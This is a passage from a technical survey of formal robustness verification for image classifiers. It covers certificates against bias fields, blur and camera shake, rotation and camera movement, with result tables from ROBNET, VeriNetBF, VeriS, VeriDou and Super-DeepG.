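where t is the density of the haze. The image x and the colour C are fixed, so each pixel changes in a straight line as t grows, and the verifier has a single variable to search. With white fog and t = 0.1, a black pixel rises by 0.1, or about 26/255, while a white pixel stays the same. An image with a black pixel leaves the 8/255 ball once t passes about 0.03. The haze in this formula is equally dense everywhere, though, and the fog in CIFAR-10-C is patchy, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

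This approach applies Mangal and colleagues' point that a verifier can work on a ball of parameters instead of a ball of pixels. It is easiest when each pixel is a linear function of the parameters. Rotation moves pixels to new positions and needs more elaborate bounds.

### From a bias field to a layer

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to lighting that varies smoothly across an image. The model comes from the bias fields of MRI scans, and medical software already uses it. For example, TorchIO's *RandomBiasField* adds artificial bias fields to scans, using polynomials with random coefficients. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (Tian and colleagues, 2020) uses bias fields as an attack, finding smooth polynomial fields that make chest X-ray classifiers give wrong answers.

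For a row of n pixels, a bias field of order k has the value

B(a)ᵢ = a₀ + a₁(i/n) + a₂(i/n)² + … + aₖ(i/n)ᵏ

at pixel i. The bias-field transformation uses one such field to multiply the image and another to add to it:

x′ = x ⊙ B(a_m) + B(a_a),

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors pixel by pixel. For a two-dimensional picture, the terms are products of a power of the row position and a power of the column position, each from 0 to k. A field of order three therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients.

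Fields of order zero are constant across the image. The additive field alone shifts brightness, and the multiplicative field alone scales all pixel values by one factor. Together they can reduce contrast, because scaling each pixel's distance from the mean μ by a factor c gives cx + (1 − c)μ. Uniform grey haze has the same form. The bias-field model can therefore express simple versions of fog and low contrast, the corruptions on which smoothed networks did worst.

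The formula multiplies image values by coefficients, which looks nonlinear. But a verifier checks one image at a time, so the image values are constants and only the coefficients vary. A small example makes this concrete. Take four pixels with values 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and fields of order one with coefficients m₀ and m₁ (multiplicative) and a₀ and a₁ (additive). Each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the four coefficients, with these weights:

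| Pixel | Weight of m₀ | Weight of m₁ | Weight of a₀ | Weight of a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |

The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) reproduce the original image. The coefficients (1.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0) describe stronger light on the left and a slight increase in overall brightness, and produce pixel values of 0.47, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.23.

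The table is the weight matrix of a fully connected layer with four inputs and four outputs. The matrix is different for each image, but the classifier's weights stay the same. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that finding the worst bias field for the classifier is equivalent to finding the worst point in a box of coefficients for the extended network, which is this layer followed by the classifier. The layer adds no approximation, so any verifier or certified training method for L-infinity balls applies directly.

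With four pixels, there are as many coefficients as pixels, so the number of variables does not fall. On a CIFAR-10 image, a multiplicative field of order three replaces 3,072 variables with 16. The number is this low partly because the same field multiplies all three colour channels, so the model leaves out changes in the colour of the light.

A 16-dimensional box is small enough to split into pieces, since halving every side gives 65,536 smaller boxes, compared with 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a ball of 3,072 pixel values. VeriNetBF, a tool built by Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, combines this kind of splitting with symbolic bounds and uses graphics processors. The tests included ImageNet and fastMRI, a collection of MRI scans from New York University. The tool can analyse networks with up to 11 million trainable parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, but these figures don't measure the share of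 images it could certify.

### How much uneven lighting the certificates cover

Henriksen and Lomuscio used only multiplicative fields of order three in their experiments. A single number ε sets the size of the box. The constant coefficient can range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients can range from −ε/15 to ε/15.

They report results for ε of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40, without a unit. Taken literally, ε = 40 would let the light multiply pixel values by anything from −39 to 41, so the numbers must be on some other scale. A related benchmark in the 2022 verification competition uses a plain fraction, ε = 0.06, so the most natural reading is that these are percentages and ε = 40 means 0.40. They could also be steps of 1/255, a common unit for pixel changes, in which case ε = 40 would mean 0.157.

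The largest setting allows changes well beyond the usual L-infinity balls under either interpretation of ε. Uniform scaling alone can change a pixel of value 0.6 by up to 61/255 if ε is a percentage, or 24/255 if it is a number of steps. CIFAR-10 certificates for L-infinity balls usually cover a radius of at most 8/255.

The allowance for unevenness is much smaller, because the limit of ε/15 applies to each term separately. If ε = 0.40, a left-to-right gradient can vary by at most 0.40/15, or 2.7% of the original brightness, from one side to the other, because it has only one coefficient besides the constant. A left-to-right pattern that may also curve has three coefficients and can reach 8%. Hoffmann describes a gradual variation of 10–20% as common in MRI, so even with the 8% limit, the largest certificates don't cover an ordinary 10% gradient from left to right.

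The box contains fields with more variation, but they concentrate it in one corner of the image. Where the row and column positions both equal 1, all 15 terms are at full strength and together can change the factor by ε. In the middle of the image, most terms are small, and the same 15 coefficients can change the factor by only 0.17ε. For most of the image, the permitted change is mainly a uniform scaling. Henriksen and Lomuscio took these ranges from the earlier verification work and do not discuss this consequence. The method would allow ranges that cover realistic gradients better, but the certified figures would then change and perhaps be lower.

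These certificates also leave out the additive field, so they do not cover haze, stray light in a lens or an additive brightness shift. Those can brighten a black pixel, which multiplication cannot do. Hard-edged shadows are not covered either, because low-order polynomials change only gradually.

What a bias-field certificate covers also depends on which image it is centered on. A norm-ball certificate around the delivered image can cover the undistorted one because distance is the same in both directions, but scaling lacks this symmetry. If poor light reduces every pixel to 70% of its value, a certificate around the original image for factors from 0.6 to 1.4 would cover the dark image. Recovering the original requires a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a certificate around the dark image for the same range would not cover the original.

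### Why interval bounds waste the structure

A transformation layer has only a few inputs, but IBP loses that advantage at the first step. If a brightness shift changes every pixel by the same β, with β between −λ and λ, IBP stores a separate range for each pixel after the transformation layer, from xᵢ − λ to xᵢ + λ, without the constraint that all pixels share one β. Together, these ranges make up the whole L-infinity ball of radius λ, so the bounds at every later layer are the same as if the verifier had started from that ball.

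Henriksen and Lomuscio prove in general that, for a brightness shift of up to λ, IBP gives exactly the same output bounds as for the full L-infinity ball of radius λ. Although the shifts form only a line segment inside the ball, IBP can certify them only when it can certify the whole ball.

For example, if a network's only output is x₁ − x₂, adding β to both pixels leaves the output unchanged. IBP combines the highest possible x₁ with the lowest possible x₂, and vice versa, so its bounds allow the output to rise or fall by 2λ. If x₁ − x₂ = 0.15 and λ = 0.1, IBP puts the output between −0.05 and 0.35 and cannot establish its sign. A symbolic method writes the output as (x₁ + β) − (x₂ + β), cancels β and obtains 0.15. Image classifiers often detect edges by computing differences between neighbouring pixels, so IBP can make this kind of error throughout their early layers.

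The same happens with uneven light. In the four-pixel image, let m₀ vary from 0.9 to 1.1 and m₁ from −0.1 to 0.1, with no additive field. The difference between the second and third pixels is 0.2m₀ − 0.05m₁, which lies between 0.175 and 0.225. IBP first bounds the second pixel between 0.68 and 0.92 and the third between 0.495 and 0.705. It then bounds their difference between −0.025 and 0.425, which wrongly allows the third pixel to be brighter than the second.

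### Training with symbolic bounds

Henriksen and Lomuscio compare two training methods that differ in how they bound the inner layers. Both finish with reversed symbolic interval propagation (RSIP). RSIP starts from a score at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear expression in the network's inputs. Replacing a ReLU with straight lines requires the range of that ReLU's input.

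RSIP-IBP, their name for CROWN-IBP, gets these ranges from IBP. Their own method, RSIP-SSIP, gets them from standard symbolic interval propagation (SSIP), which starts at the inputs and carries a linear lower and upper bound for every neuron forward. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Build the transformation layer for the image and place it in front of the classifier.
2. Use SSIP to bound every neuron in terms of the bias-field coefficients.
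3. Use RSIP to bound how far the score of each wrong class could exceed the score of the correct class, for the worst coefficients in the box.
4. Multiply this robustness loss by a weight α, add it to the ordinary classification loss, and adjust the network.

ROBNET, the toolkit that implements both methods, also runs IBP before SSIP and keeps the tighter range for each neuron. If the bounds already prove that an image is classified correctly, that image adds nothing to the robustness loss. ROBNET also skips this loss for images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that both choices improved training.

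SSIP is practical only because there are so few inputs. Henriksen and Lomuscio show that one step takes about n_b + 2nᵢ + 3 times as much computation as passing an image through the network, where n_b is the number of output bounds and nᵢ the number of inputs. The factor is 45 with ten classes and 16 coefficients, but it would be 6,157 for a ball of CIFAR-10 pixels. Graphics processors do much of this work in parallel, so training slows down by less than this factor. The table gives the seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images).

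| Network | Ordinary training | RSIP-IBP | RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 29 | 99 | 138 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 30 | 97–137 | 253–273 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 31 | 149 | 703 |
| MRI | about 5 | 59–63 | 136–145 |

Henriksen and Lomuscio emphasise that RSIP-SSIP takes only eight to nine times as long as ordinary training, but that figure is for the medium network. RSIP-SSIP takes about 23 times as long on the large network and nearly 30 times as long on MRI scans. They attribute the higher factor for MRI to the larger images, which need larger transformation layers.

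The transformation can also push pixel values above 1, which no image file can store. ROBNET therefore adds a clipping layer straight after the transformation layer. It computes

−(ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 1) − 1),

which turns any value above 1 into 1 and any negative value into 0. For a value of 1.3, the inner ReLU leaves 1.3, the outer one turns −0.3 into 0, and the result is 1. Building the limit from ReLUs means that the verifier needs no new rules for it. The price is two more ReLUs per pixel, and symbolic bounds become looser for bright pixels that might or might not clip.

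### Results on photographs and brain scans

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 7,023 brain MRI slices of 128 × 128 pixels, which the network sorts into four tumour classes. Henriksen and Lomuscio first trained each network normally for 200 epochs. They then added the robustness loss while increasing the perturbation size from zero over 100 epochs, and finally trained further at the full size. Each pair in the table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images, then the percentage of test images certified. The CIFAR-10 columns are for the medium network with α = 1.

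| ε | CIFAR-10, RSIP-IBP | CIFAR-10, RSIP-SSIP | MRI, RSIP-IBP | MRI, RSIP-SSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 / 77.8 | 81.6 / 81.3 | 98.2 / 98.1 | 97.6 / 97.5 |
| 5 | 72.1 / 71.3 | 81.0 / 78.5 | 97.1 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 96.6 |
| 10 | 66.8 / 64.9 | 79.6 / 75.1 | 97.2 / 92.1 | 97.9 / 96.1 |
| 20 | 54.8 / 49.6 | 78.7 / 70.2 | 95.3 / 71.2 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
| 40 | 46.3 / 35.2 | 76.6 / 62.9 | 87.4 / 44.3 | 97.4 / 96.6 |

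Networks trained with RSIP-SSIP outperform IBP-trained networks everywhere except on MRI at the smallest setting, and their lead grows with ε. The final test used RSIP-SSIP to verify both sets of networks, so the difference comes from training and not from a looser check of the IBP-trained networks.

This is an exception to the usual finding that tighter bounds make certified training worse, and Henriksen and Lomuscio expected it. They accept that loose interval bounds can help when every pixel varies independently, but argue that the bounds become too loose when a few coefficients control the whole image. The results support this argument, although the experiments do not separate the effect of tighter bounds from the effects of other differences between the two methods.

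At ε = 40, raising the weight α from 0.25 to 4 increased the certified share under RSIP-SSIP from 58.6% to 66.1%, while accuracy stayed close to 77%. The best RSIP-IBP result was 35.2%, at α = 1. The published claim of "up to 31% higher" certified robustness is the difference between the two methods' best results, in percentage points. Since 4 was the largest weight tested, a higher one might raise the certified share further.

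Larger networks raised the certified share under RSIP-SSIP and slightly lowered it under RSIP-IBP. At ε = 40 and α = 1, the share rose from 56.4% for the small network to 65.9% for the large one under RSIP-SSIP, and fell from 41.2% to 34.3% under RSIP-IBP.

Certifying a large lighting change lowered accuracy only slightly. The medium network's accuracy fell about six points, from 82.9% before robust training to 76.6% afterwards. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, certifying a ball of radius 8/255 lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points. The two losses are not directly comparable because the networks and training differ, but the large gap suggests that certified training lowers accuracy mainly because a ball contains so many independent changes, and less because the changes are large.

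On MRI, robust training at ε = 40 lost only 0.4 points of accuracy and certified 96.6% of the slices. At ε = 20 it certified fewer, 94.0%, even though the ε = 40 box contains the ε = 20 box. Each figure comes from a separately trained network, and this reversal shows that chance in training can change the result by a few points. That variation is too small to affect the main comparison at ε = 40, where the two methods differ by 52 points.

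The verifier certified almost no images at larger values of ε for the networks with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it certified 65.7% of images at ε = 1, 5.7% at ε = 10 and none at ε = 20 or above. The network may still withstand every bias field on some uncertified images, because RSIP-SSIP computes one bound per score and stops, without the branch-and-bound search that could settle a doubtful case. Henriksen and Lomuscio give no attack results, which would have set an upper limit on the share of such robust images. At ε = 40, that share could be anything from zero to the standard network's accuracy of 82.9%.

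Henriksen and Lomuscio also did not test a network trained for L-infinity certificates, so their experiments show how to obtain certificates for bias fields, but not whether certificates for a pixel ball bring any robustness to bias fields outside the ball. The RSIP-IBP networks provide weak evidence on this question, since interval bounds treat the pixels as independent. At ε = 40 the medium network reached an accuracy of 46.3% and a certified share of 35.2%, fairly close to the 54.28% and 35.41% of the best network for the 8/255 ball. The evidence is weak because RSIP-IBP returns to the coefficients in its last stage and so recovers some of the shared structure. Running a bias-field verifier on a network from *CTBENCH* would answer the question directly. Henriksen and Lomuscio also did not test their own networks on CIFAR-10-C, which would show whether training for smooth scaling helps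 with fog or low contrast.

### The bias-field benchmark in the verification competition

The VeriNet team, whose verifier VeriNetBF extends, submitted a bias-field problem to the 2022 verification competition. It used a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers and 72 images, with a five-minute limit per image. With the transformation layer, the network had about 45,000 neurons and 16 inputs. At ε = 0.06, uniform scaling changes a pixel of value 0.6 by up to 9/255. In the corner where all terms are at full strength, the total change reaches 18/255. The table gives the results from Müller and colleagues.

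| Tool | Reported robust | Counterexample found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriNet | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Marabou | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CGDTest | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| VeraPak | 71 | 0 | 1 |

The two best verifiers settled 70 of the 72 cases. VeriNet took less than ten seconds for most of them and 109 seconds for the slowest. Marabou took nearly two minutes even for the images it could verify.

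CGDTest and VeraPak reported all 72 images as robust, including the one for which other tools found a counterexample, so their high counts are not evidence of strong verification. CGDTest is a testing program that searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, and failing to find one does not prove that an image is robust. It still came second on this benchmark, with 99.3% of the winner's score, because the penalty for its one error was small compared with the points for the other 71 images and the bonuses for speed.

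Pixel balls were harder for the verifiers in the same competition. Two other benchmarks also had 72 CIFAR-10 images each and a five-minute limit, with smaller networks of about 11,000 neurons and L-infinity radii below 1/255. α,β-CROWN settled 32 cases on one and 39 on the other. The comparison is not quite fair, because the MN-BaB team, which proposed the two pixel-ball benchmarks, set a separate radius for each image, at up to 70% of the smallest radius at which an attack had succeeded, while the bias-field benchmark used one ε throughout. The results still fit the expectation that 16 inputs are much easier to search than 3,072.

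The 69 proofs do not establish a certified accuracy of 96%, because the competition problems may not be a fair sample of the test set. Müller and colleagues do not say how the team trained the network or chose the images.

### Medical and aviation uses

Most applications so far are in medical imaging, where the bias field has a physical cause and has long been measured. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial based on material from a 2025 conference, shows how to verify CT and MRI classifiers against bias fields, noise and gamma changes. It covers three-dimensional scans as well as single slices. The three-dimensional case is more realistic because a scanner's bias field extends through the whole volume. A gamma change raises each pixel value to a power γ, which is not linear in γ, so a plain fully connected layer cannot represent it exactly and a verifier has to bound a curve for every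 pixel.

Some recent work does not draw on the earlier results. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, who tested networks with ordinary training on brightness changes in X-rays and skin lesion images, write that a shared brightness variable is "nontrivial to enforce" in most verification pipelines because these assume separate limits for each input. A transformation layer removes this difficulty. It takes β as its only input, connects it to every pixel with a weight of 1, uses the original image as the bias term, and is followed by a clipping layer. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied medical networks at a larger scale under clinically motivated perturbations, but VeriNetBF had been applied to fastMRI in 2021 and ROBNET to thousands of brain slices in 2023. In their comparison of verifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 cases that Marabou left open, which agrees with the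 competition results.

Segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel or voxel instead of the whole image, is harder to verify. Stuart (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, lists what sets it apart: the scans are usually three-dimensional, the datasets often contain only 30 to 50 patients, and the standard networks, U-Nets, have connections that skip over layers. A transformation layer still keeps the number of inputs low, but the verifier must check the label of every voxel.

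Researchers also propose contrast, luminosity and bias-field perturbations for the cameras of autonomous aircraft, where regulators are likely to demand proofs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, submitted a benchmark to the 2022 competition, mainly to strengthen ties between verification researchers and the aerospace industry. But the benchmark's networks predict the remaining life of mechanical parts from sensor readings, so the results provide no evidence about cameras.

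## Blur and camera shake: certifying a family of kernels

Unlike a change of lighting, which alters each pixel separately, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A transformation layer can still represent blur exactly, because a blurred pixel is a weighted average and the weights can change linearly from no blur to full blur. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses such a layer to certify networks against box blur, camera shake and sharpening. DeepCert, the 2021 tool that certifies networks against haze, could only test them against blur on sample images.

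### From a sharp image to a blurred one

An image filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The weights form a small square grid, the kernel, and applying it at every position is a convolution. For an image I and a kernel K, the new value at row i and column j is

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l],

where k and l run over the positions in the kernel, counted from its centre. If the weights sum to 1, the overall brightness stays the same. The identity kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, so it returns the original image. A box blur of size 3 gives all nine pixels a weight of 1/9. Motion blur puts equal weights along a line, which imitates the streak that a point of light leaves when the camera moves during the exposure. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, with a weight of 2 in the centre and −1/4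 on each of the four nearest neighbours.

Brückner and Lomuscio control the strength of the filter with one number, z. The kernel is the identity at z = 0 and the full filter at z = 1, and every weight changes linearly in between. For a 3 × 3 motion blur at 45 degrees, the weights are:

| Row of the kernel | Identity, z = 0 | Full blur, z = 1 | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 0, 0, z/3 |
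| Middle | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1 − 2z/3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 | z/3, 0, 0 |

The weights sum to 1 at every strength. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3. The row above it reads 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, its left and right neighbours are 0.2 and 0.8, and the row below reads 0.6, 0.4, 0.5. The blur uses only the top-right and bottom-left neighbours, so the new value is

0.9 · z/3 + 0.3 · (1 − 2z/3) + 0.6 · z/3 = 0.3 + 0.3z.

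The same calculation works for every pixel. The layer's bias is the original image, and its weight for each pixel is the fully blurred value minus the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, the layer has one input and 3,072 outputs, and building it takes two ordinary convolutions. The pixel in the example changes by more than 8/255 once z exceeds about 0.10, so even a faint blur can take an image outside the usual certified balls.

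As z grows from 0 to 1, the image moves along a straight line in pixel space. Brückner and Lomuscio checked this line with Venus, a verifier that, like VeriNetBF, computes symbolic bounds and splits the input range. On a short piece of the range, few ReLUs switch between zero and a positive value, so the symbolic bounds are nearly exact.

### Results for blur, sharpening and camera shake

The largest network tested was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 50 images that the network classified correctly were certified. Each certificate covers all strengths from zero to the stated limit.

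| Filter | Size 3, up to 0.2 | Size 3, up to 1.0 | Size 5, up to 1.0 | Size 9, up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 46 | 32 | 22 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 47 | 42 | 30 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 46 | 40 | 26 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 46 | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 46 | 35 | 23 | 21 |

Every run ended with a proof or a counterexample, so these counts are exact for the 50 images. Verifiers for pixel balls rarely settle every image. With one variable to search, Venus took about 75 to 300 seconds per image. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the size and strength of the kernel affected the results much more than the size of the network did.

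At a strength of 0.2, three to six images failed with every filter, presumably because they lie close to a decision boundary. At the other extreme, a box blur of size 9 averages 81 pixels of a picture only 32 pixels wide, so it is unsurprising that 40 out of 50 images failed. Sharpening does much less damage, and Brückner and Lomuscio suggest this is because blurring destroys information while sharpening emphasises edges and texture. But the layer they describe does not clip pixel values, so some of the certified sharpened images may contain values below 0 or above 1.

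The angle of the blur matters more on MNIST. Three small fully connected networks provided 45 test cases. With kernels of size 9 and strengths up to 1.0, the verifier certified 36 of them for vertical motion blur, 26 for horizontal, 16 at 45° and 13 at 135°. Part of the difference arises because nine pixels along a diagonal span about 41% more distance than nine along a row. Many digits also have upright strokes, which vertical blur only lengthens. The verifier certified 9 cases for box blur and 43 for sharpening.

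The strength z sets how much of the full blur is mixed with the sharp image, not how far the camera moved. At z = 0.5, a nine-pixel motion blur is an even mixture of the sharp image and the full streak. A camera that moves about half as far leaves a five-pixel streak with no sharp image underneath, and the nine-pixel family does not contain that kernel at any strength. Certifying all shakes up to nine pixels therefore takes several runs, or a layer with more inputs. The method allows any number of inputs, each of which adds one convolution. The method also applies the same kernel everywhere, whereas a camera that rotates around its line of sight blurs the edges of a picture more than the centre.

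### Why a box around each pixel fails

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to cover every blur of a given size at once in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022). For each pixel, they used the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood as limits. The verifier then let each pixel vary between its limits independently of the others. In the 3 × 3 example, the centre pixel can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, while the 45° blur only moves it from 0.3 to 0.6.

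A proof for this set would cover every blur kernel of that size, including blur that varies across the picture, because any average of neighbouring pixels lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Each limit is also attainable. For example, a kernel with a single 1 in the top-left corner gives the centre pixel the value 0.1.

But that kernel does the same to all the other pixels, which shifts the whole picture by one step. In the box, one pixel can take its lowest value while the next takes its highest, which usually requires two different kernels. The box therefore contains many images that no blur produces.

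This problem is severe for handwritten digits. If a stroke is at most two pixels wide, every pixel in it has a black pixel in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so the box includes a version of the digit with that stroke erased. With a 9 × 9 neighbourhood, any stroke less than nine pixels wide can be erased, so the boxes around nearly all digits contain the same blank image. No network can then have certificates for two different classes among these digits, as with L-infinity balls of radius 0.5.

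On their own small networks, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed certified at most 30% of correctly classified images. They also found that larger fully connected networks were less robust, but some of this trend may come from their verifier, whose bounds loosen with depth.

Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and ran it on ResNet18 and three benchmarks from the verification competition, with kernels of size 3, 5, 7 and 9. None of the 788 runs produced a proof. The verifier found counterexamples in 784 and reached no decision in four. On ResNet18 with kernels of size 3, it found counterexamples for all 50 images, while the kernel family gave proofs for 32 to 46 of the 50 at full strength, depending on the filter.

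This is the clearest evidence in the blur literature of the drawback of bounding each pixel independently. We can learn little about blur from the 784 counterexamples, because a misclassified image from the box need not be a blurred version of any image. In the kernel family, every counterexample for blur is an image that the stated filter produces, and z gives the exact strength of the blur.

### VeriS and the meaning of 78%

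*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) introduced VeriS, a tool that builds transformation layers for photographs, spoken commands and heart recordings. For a filter P that acts the same way everywhere, such as blur in an image or an echo in a recording, the layer computes x + z(P ∗ x − x). This is Brückner and Lomuscio's formula in different notation, with the same single input.

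The VeriS paper reports that the tool "successfully verifies 78%" of 5,508 problems, but this figure counts every problem that the verifier settled, including those where it found a counterexample. The detailed results add up to 3,529 proofs of robustness (64%), 760 counterexamples (14%) and 1,219 unsettled problems (22%). For motion blur on three image networks, they are:

| Range of strengths | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
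|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

Only 4% of these 1,620 blur problems remained undecided, even with a 30-second time limit. The choice of what to split was important. α,β-CROWN settled at least 90% of the filter problems for sound and heart recordings when it split the range of z, but less than 40% when it split at individual ReLUs.

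The VeriS evaluation also repeated the comparison with per-pixel boxes, after extending them to kernels with negative weights. The boxes yielded no proofs on the 3,564 filter problems, even at the lowest strength, and the paper calls the resulting counterexamples spurious.

### VeriDou: free kernel entries and pixel noise

A family with one variable fixes the direction of the blur in advance, but a camera can shake at any angle. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues address this in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) with VeriDou, which gives every kernel entry its own variable. To cover 5 × 5 motion blurs at all angles from 0° to 45°, they mark the 11 entries that the streak crosses as it turns and let each range from 0 to 1/5.

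VeriDou then models sensor noise on top of the blur by adding an independent change of up to 0.04, or about 10/255, to all or half of the pixels. The blur and noise still fit into one linear layer, but that layer now has an input for each free kernel entry and each noisy pixel. With a 9 × 9 kernel and noise on a whole CIFAR-10 image, it can have 81 + 3,072 = 3,153 inputs, so most of the advantage of a small search space is gone.

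Treating the kernel entries as separate variables also drops the requirement that the weights sum to 1. A true five-pixel streak has five entries of 1/5. The stated ranges allow all 11 entries to be 1/5, which makes an evenly lit area 2.2 times as bright, or all of them to be zero, which turns the picture black. The VeriS paper warns that separate variables can cause spurious counterexamples for this reason. The experiments presumably used narrower ranges. A set containing a black image would again limit each network's certificates to one class, yet VeriDou produced proofs for about a third of its problems with ranges of angles and no added noise.

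The table shows how the α,β-CROWN results for horizontal motion blur change as the set widens, with 300 problems in each row.

| Permitted changes | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur, variable strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Separate entries, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Separate entries, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

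Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that seem robust to blur are much weaker under realistic combinations of blur and noise, but much of the drop from 135 proofs to 50 may come from the familiar difficulty of certifying an L-infinity ball, here with a radius slightly above 8/255. A larger set always contains at least as many counterexamples, and the noise here is the worst possible choice for each pixel. Real sensor noise is random, and networks withstand random noise far more easily. Cameras do produce blur and noise together, though, and a proof for the widest set would cover that combination.

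Their comparison with noise alone does not establish how much the blur contributes. They report that noise alone produces counterexamples for 0–20% of problems, depending on the network. These rates match those in a separate experiment with noise of 0.01, a quarter of the size used in the table, so they may understate the effect of the larger noise.

VeriDou can also let the entries of arbitrary kernels vary. In one set of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN left 87 undecided when a fifth of the entries could vary and 168 when all of them could. It also found fewer counterexamples, 58 instead of 81, most likely because it ran out of time more often.

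### Rotation, scaling and camera movement

A blur kernel sets how much each neighbouring pixel, at its fixed position, contributes to the new value. Stretching or rotating an image moves its content, so a pixel in the new image takes its value from a different place in the original, usually a point between pixels.

VeriS handles a one-dimensional case exactly. Time-warping speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others. Sample i takes its value from position i + z·cᵢ, where cᵢ is a fixed offset, and the weight of each original sample j is

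max(0, 1 − |i + z·cᵢ − j|).

The layer computes this weight for every pair of positions. A recording with 4,000 samples has 16 million pairs, and each needs three ReLUs, so the network grows to 48 million neurons, compared with 41,000 for a filter. VeriS settled 49% of the time-warping problems, all with proofs, at strengths of up to 0.3.

Rotation adds another difficulty because no single linear layer can reproduce how a pixel's value changes with the angle. The pixel's source position depends on the sine and cosine of the angle, so it moves along an arc as the picture turns, and the pixel's value rises and falls as the source point passes over light and dark areas. Under scaling, the source position depends on 1 divided by the scale factor.

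DeepG, a tool from 2019, instead encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and find the line that stays below all of these values with the smallest average gap.
2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, known as a Lipschitz constant.
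3. Cut the range of angles into pieces, measure the gap at the middle of each, and subtract the most by which it could shrink before the end of the piece. If the result is negative anywhere, lower the line to compensate.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree and a one-degree range is divided into 250 pieces. Every angle is then within 0.002° of the middle of a piece, so the gap can be at most 0.001 smaller than the nearest measured value. The same reasoning applies to the upper line. Because the lines depend on the shared angle, they preserve much of the connection between pixels, but the narrow space between the lines still contains some images that no rotation produces.

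Super-DeepG, the new tool from Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, follows the same plan but replaces the slow searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On the first 100 MNIST test images, both tools certified 98% for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4. On CIFAR-10, both certified 65% for rotations of up to 10°, with DeepG taking about 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG about 8 seconds. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, where it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° on a network without special training for rotation.

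Verifying the range of angles in thin slices can certify a much larger share of images. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images with 6° slices and 98% with 1° slices. With thin enough slices, even independent pixel bounds can work. An older tool, FGV, uses such bounds with slices as thin as 0.0002° and certifies 63% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, but only on a network trained for this method. On the network for which Super-DeepG certified 65%, FGV never got above 23%, however thin the slices. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed did not use slices, so each of their boxes had to cover every possible kernel.

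*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the line-fitting approach to a camera that moves in three dimensions. When a camera turns to one side, a traffic sign changes shape as well as position, because its near and far edges shrink by different amounts. The formula for each pixel's source position therefore includes a division by depth. The method assumes a flat scene, such as a sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it.

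The share of images certified is mostly low. Durand and colleagues certified 76% of MNIST images against sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. On a traffic-sign network, they certified no images under any of the six movements they tested. They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. It had no robust training, and they certified 16% of its images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm and 1% when it rotated by up to 1°.

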